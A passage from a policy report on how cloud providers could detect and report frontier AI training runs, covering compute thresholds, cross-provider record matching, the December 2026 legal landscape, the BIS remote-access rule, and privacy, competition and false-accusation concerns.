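Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can't avoid the labels by disguising a job, because a disguise can add activity but can't reduce the computation, speed or bandwidth that training needs. Their argument is convincing for total computation, but less so for bandwidth, which low-communication training reduces, and for speed, which a developer can lower by using more sites.

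The labels also depend on size, not on the kind of work. The inference service in the earlier example ran on at least 8,000 chips with a fast network. At peak speed, 8,000 H100s reach 10^24 operations in about 35 hours, so a provider would label the service as training.

Seferis and Fist would rather flag some jobs wrongly than miss a training run. They expect the burden to be acceptable because few companies can afford frontier training, which they put at around $100 million. But their limits also apply to much smaller jobs. At $2 per H100-hour, a job with a capacity of 10^24 FLOP costs about $560,000, and a customer could exceed the speed limit by renting 1,100 H100s for an hour. A regulator would therefore have to inspect many customers whose jobs were far smaller than a frontier run.

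A provider could flag fewer jobs by using a classifier based on power or other readings, but it would then miss some training jobs. Missing even one can bring the total below the threshold, because the second stage adds up only flagged jobs. If one of the three providers in the example mislabelled its job as inference, the central body's total would fall to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. All the providers would need similar standards, since a developer could send jobs to the least careful one.

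Seferis and Fist argue for their method but don't test it on real or simulated cloud records. They recommend revising the limits regularly, citing an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year.

### What providers would have to share

A central body would need only a short record for each flagged job: a customer identifier, the start and end times, the capacity, the measured operations if available, and the volume and destinations of external traffic. Seferis and Fist suggest using identifiers instead of legal names. Each company must have the same identifier at every provider so that the body can total its compute use correctly.

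Reconciling records across accounts and providers takes reliable identity checks. Egan and Heim recommended that the United States require computing providers to carry out these checks, an idea Microsoft had already proposed. Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to verify their customers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, disagrees, saying that American cloud providers have no binding duty to verify customers or to share that information with the government. Providers probably collect some identity information anyway, especially from their largest customers, but two subsidiaries of one developer could still appear as unrelated companies.

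Traffic records can help connect jobs that customer identities fail to link. If one provider's cluster sends 800 gigabytes every hour and another provider's cluster receives 800 gigabytes at the same times, the two jobs are probably connected, whoever rented the chips. Seferis and Fist compare traffic only between jobs that belong to one customer, but a central body could look for such matches among all flagged jobs.

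A run that moves from one provider to another leaves a weaker trace. The developer has to transfer the partly trained model. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that means moving about 0.8 terabytes of parameters, or 6.5 terabytes with everything needed to resume training. A transfer of that size between the end of one job and the start of another may indicate that both belong to the same run, but developers also move finished models, and they may keep a copy in storage elsewhere for days.

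Providers rent chips from one another, so two companies may report the same machines. The central body would have to compare serial numbers before adding up the records. Otherwise, it could count the same computation twice and suspect a customer who had stayed below the threshold.

#### How much traffic is suspicious?

Seferis and Fist calculate their traffic limit by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figure before the reduction is about 970,000 terabytes. The table shows the effect of two possible reductions.

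| Training across two sites | Data sent by each site | Above a limit of 970 TB? | Above a limit of 9.7 TB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 970,000 TB | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 1,900 TB | Yes | Yes |
| The same, compressed 146 times | 13 TB | No | Yes |

The lower limit flags all three, but it would also flag a customer who copied a finished model of that size about a dozen times.

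Seferis and Fist expect the exchanges to stand out because they happen at regular intervals and because a training run should otherwise send little data outside. Kryś and colleagues point out that a developer could lengthen the intervals to obscure the pattern. Seferis and Fist also doubted that low-communication training would scale, citing experiments with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. The later Covenant-72B is more than 70 times that size, though still far from frontier scale.

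Seferis and Fist concede that the method fails in one case, when parallel training involves almost no communication. For example, a developer might train the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end. The providers would then have no regular exchanges to match, and Seferis and Fist say verification built into the hardware may become necessary.

Payments could still connect the accounts. Rahman lists forensic accounting, the tracing of money through financial records, as one countermeasure to divided training. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing whether an organisation's cash flows are consistent, though they consider this a supplementary check because an organisation can forge documents. If one company ultimately pays for jobs at four providers, a central body has a reason to add those jobs together even if the clusters never exchanged data.

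## Who may see the records, and what they reveal

A central body can add up jobs from several providers only if those providers may lawfully pass on their records. In early December 2026, few laws required them to. The main laws on large AI models place duties on developers, who report their own figures. A new American rule applies to data centres, but it mainly concerns who their customers are.

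### Duties on developers and providers

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the duty | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | Developers and cluster owners | Large training runs; location and capacity of large clusters |
| Customer-identification proposal (US, 2024) | Never took effect | Cloud providers | Identity of foreign customers; some of their training runs |
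| Remote-access rule (US, 2026) | In force | Chip exporters and data-centre operators | Checks on who owns the customers; a licence above a size limit |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | In force | Developers | Training compute, training time, energy use |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | In force | Developers | Safety plans and incident reports |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developers | Safety plans and incident reports |

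None of these measures creates a general duty to hand over network maps, flow records or chip readings, or even routine copies of a customer's bills. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

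The 2024 proposal came closest to giving American cloud providers a regular role. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the government when one of those customers trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers who used enough computing power for a frontier model. CNAS said in 2026 that American providers still had no binding duty to verify customers.

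The European Union's AI Act calls the developer of a model its "provider", so a duty on providers doesn't fall on the company that rents out the chips. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a training run passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer's technical documentation must give the training compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy use.

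Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. That could include a cloud bill or a training log from the developer's files. The article gives the Commission no similar power over the cloud company, whose copies the developer can't edit.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither requires cloud providers to monitor training. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required cluster operators to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep a record of the time and IP address of each login. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the federal FRONTIER Act that would override only less stringent state laws.

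Energy law comes closer than AI law to requiring telemetry. Heim and colleagues cite a European directive that requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy consumption and their incoming and outgoing data traffic. Roughly 500 H100s and their servers would draw that much power. But the figures cover a whole site, so they can't show which customer used the power. Malaysia may introduce a similar rule. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

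### The American rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in a third country. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

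Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from a law firm, gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). American export rules calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 in 16-bit arithmetic and almost exactly the same in 8-bit (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). The limit therefore doesn't depend on the number format, unlike a threshold in plain operations per second:

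12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

At 35% utilisation, 758 H100s would take more than 14 months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 758-chip limit is slightly below the 800 to 1,100 H100s that Seferis and Fist's speed limit implies for a 10^26 FLOP run. A provider can check compliance with the 758-chip limit from allocation records alone, without knowing what the chips did.

#### Linked data centres

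The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company at each of two sites. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they provide 15.8 million, which is above it. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on how the sites are connected, so a dated network map could be important evidence.

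The definition is based on how an operator uses its sites and, unlike the 2023 executive order, sets no minimum bandwidth. It is unclear whether two sites would count as linked if they belong to different companies and exchange data only once an hour, as in low-communication training. If they don't, a customer could stay under the limit by renting from both.

#### Customer checks

Exporters must find out who uses the computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects them to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including direct and indirect ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking. If the data centre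 won't or can't supply enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign.

A data centre that starts providing computing above the limit after the sale needs a licence itself. A data centre that did so before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

These checks let chip sellers learn about their customers' customers. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, Nvidia will also refuse to sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. To apply that policy, Nvidia has to know how each buyer divides its chips among tenants, or trust what the buyer reports.

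One exemption from the licence requirement covers chips used for commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for an online shop or posts for a social network. A data centre that relied on it would need some evidence of what the customer was using the chips for. The classifiers described earlier mostly separate training from other work, which doesn't show whether the exemption applies, since recommender systems also have to be trained.

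#### Is the rule lawful?

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to say export rules don't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* says cloud companies had built their compliance on that understanding for nearly twenty years.

BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer authority. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by mid-November. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would let the government extend export controls to remote use that could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill's supporters in the Senate had argued that the law needed to change. Senator McCormick's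 office (2025) published a statement that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access, which opponents of the new rule can now quote.

BIS presents the rule as a control on what happens to exported chips, a narrower claim than a power over cloud services in general. Congress may settle the matter. In early December, Eastland reported that the annual defence bill was expected to include the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own remote-access provisions. The wording will affect providers, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version of the earlier bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

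### What the records reveal without any content

Providers often say they don't look at customers' code or data. A rival could learn a lot without seeing either. The table uses a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B as its example.

| What an observer notices | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 16,384 chips start exchanging data at regular intervals | A large training run has begun |
| Flow sizes and the pattern of partners | How the developer divided the model, and its rough size |
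| The exchanges stop and restart many times | Hardware or software trouble, and perhaps a delay |
| The large group breaks up | Training has ended or moved elsewhere |
| The cluster sends 0.8 terabytes to each of several regions | The developer may be preparing a launch |
| Many small groups become busier during the day | Users have access, and demand follows their working hours |

Even without other records, bills reveal how much a developer spends on computing. At $2 an hour, the chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $62 million. A competitor could use such a figure to judge how low the developer could set its prices, and an investor could use it to estimate how fast the developer was spending money.

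Traffic to the outside world can reveal sales. At Cankaya's estimate of about 250 bytes for each token sent to a user, a service sending 100 terabytes a day delivers about 400 billion tokens. That total would be wrong if the service bundled tokens together or sent images, but changes in traffic from month to month would still show whether the service was growing.

Records from several customers also reveal how many large customers the provider has, how much it depends on the biggest, and how much of its capacity is idle. A customer who knew that a third of the chips were idle would be in a stronger position to negotiate a new contract.

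Removing names doesn't protect customers if there are few of them. Suppose a provider publishes a total of 20 million chip-hours for a region with two large customers. A customer that used 12 million knows the other used 8 million. Statistical agencies avoid this by withholding totals with too few contributors, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a provider might have to withhold most of the totals a regulator cares about.

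### Contracts, privacy law and competition law

In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect cluster and node readings to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have released some data of this kind for research. Providers also pass customer records to other companies for fraud prevention, credit checks and marketing, and to governments that make an enforceable request.

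A contract for a large cluster usually limits such uses more tightly than a standard privacy policy. The provider may promise to keep usage confidential, disclose it only when the law requires, and warn the customer first where that is legal. The warning protects honest customers, but it also gives dishonest ones time to change the computing job. American banks face the same problem when they report suspicious transactions, and the law forbids them to tell the customer about the report.

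#### Getting records by legal order

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits what a company that offers computing to the public may tell the government about a customer. Investigators can subpoena the customer's name, session times, type of service and means of payment. For most other records that don't include content, they need the customer's consent, a warrant or a court order. To get the order, they have to show that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation.

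Flow records and power readings would probably fall into this second group, although Congress did not have AI clusters in mind when it passed the Act in 1986. If so, a regulator could not collect them routinely without a new law or the customer's consent. A provider could make consent a condition of renting a very large cluster. The Act mainly limits disclosure to governments, so contracts and trade-secret law are the main protection against a provider passing the same records to a rival.

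#### Personal data

European privacy law protects information about people, but most cluster records describe machines. A log entry showing that one chip sent 34 megabytes to another normally doesn't identify anyone. However, Heim and colleagues note that customer-identity records can include telephone numbers, identity documents and web cookies. Logs of a chatbot's outside traffic can also contain its users' IP addresses.

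Privacy law restricts identity checks more than it restricts telemetry, for which trade secrets are the bigger concern. A regulator could reduce both problems by asking only for a company identifier and chip readings, and leaving passports and users' addresses with the provider.

#### Providers as competitors

Competition law makes it difficult for providers to share records with one another, because exchanging current data on customers and spare capacity could help them avoid competing on price. Seferis and Fist's method needs records from every provider, so it would be safer for each to report separately to a public body that did not pass one provider's data to another.

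Some providers also compete with their own customers. Heim and colleagues mention Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google, and Google develops frontier models of its own. A law that required providers to work out the size and progress of each large run would also require some of them to study their rivals. Assigning this work to compliance staff who have no contact with the provider's AI developers would reduce the risk that the provider uses the information to compete, but outsiders would find it hard to check that the separation held.

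Heim and colleagues expect limited effects on competition, because their scheme covers only providers with very large AI clusters and customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That protects small companies from the cost of compliance. But the conflict of interest is greatest among the large companies that the scheme would cover.

### Arguments over provider oversight

Heim and colleagues argue that governments need a source besides developers' own reports, because developers have growing reasons to hide or distort information. Developers can also make honest mistakes. Pedersen and colleagues found jobs where training software had reported about three times the true utilisation. A provider with its own counters could notice either problem.

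Providers would have few customers to check. At $2 an hour and 35% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s costs about $160 million, and a provider knows which of its customers spend that much. It also already has most of the necessary records. Heim and colleagues compare the provider's role to that of airlines, which check passengers' identities, and banks, which keep records and question suspicious payments. Records would also help investigators find out who trained a model and where after an accident.

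The provider can also enforce rules. Before it hands over a large cluster, it could ask for proof that the developer has notified the government of the planned run. That check needs no telemetry. If the developer lied, the provider could slow the job or cut off access.

#### False accusations

A wrong flag could cost a customer its reputation, its access to chips or a product launch. In the earlier example, where 10 jobs in 1,010 were training, only about one flag in four was right. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to investigate before they report anyone. The provider would

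1. verify the identity of any customer seeking a cluster large enough for frontier training,
2. ask what the customer intends to run,
3. compare the declaration with an automatic classification, and
4. follow up where the result is uncertain.

If the follow-up cleared 28 of the 31 innocent jobs, the provider would refer 13 jobs to the regulator, 3 of them wrongly. That would be a large improvement, but it depends on innocent customers providing convincing evidence. An inference company could show request logs, but a company running secret research might choose to remain under suspicion rather than disclose its work.

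The opposite mistake may be just as likely. A provider that earns $160 million from one customer has a strong reason to accept a weak explanation. Penalties for careless checks would counter this, though they would also encourage providers to report every doubtful case.

#### Commercial surveillance

Heim and colleagues propose two ways to limit what governments see. Regulators could follow national trends through combined, anonymous statistics. Providers would keep the records on individual customers, releasing high-level usage figures on request and details only when enforcement or a court case required them. Heim and colleagues compare the approach with selective tax audits.

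The records are cheap to store. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings, taken every second from 16,384 chips for 60 days, would fill about 6 terabytes at eight bytes per reading. But stored records attract thieves, so it makes sense to delete detail that no rule requires. To check a total against a threshold, a provider could calculate each chip's operations as the readings arrived and keep only hourly sums. Someone who obtained these sums could not see the training steps or how the model was divided. But an investigator could not later use them to find out which chips had shared a job, or whether the job had been training.

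Confidential computing could eventually replace most of this disclosure with a single signed statement, such as "this job used less than 10^25 FLOP". Until then, someone has to see some of the underlying records to check such a claim.

#### Customers who leave

A developer who dislikes oversight can rent chips in another country, so Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential. They also warn that foreign governments may stop buying from American providers that report to Washington. The remote-access rule offers one way to address the problem, because its conditions apply to American chips wherever they are. But it covers only customers tied to certain countries, and it gives other governments a reason to look for chips elsewhere.

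#### Companies that own their clusters

The argument that providers offer an independent check is weakest for developers that own their data centres. A law could require these developers to keep the same records, as Heim and colleagues want, but the additional figures would still come from the developer. For an independent source, the regulator would also need the right to inspect the site or install its own meters.
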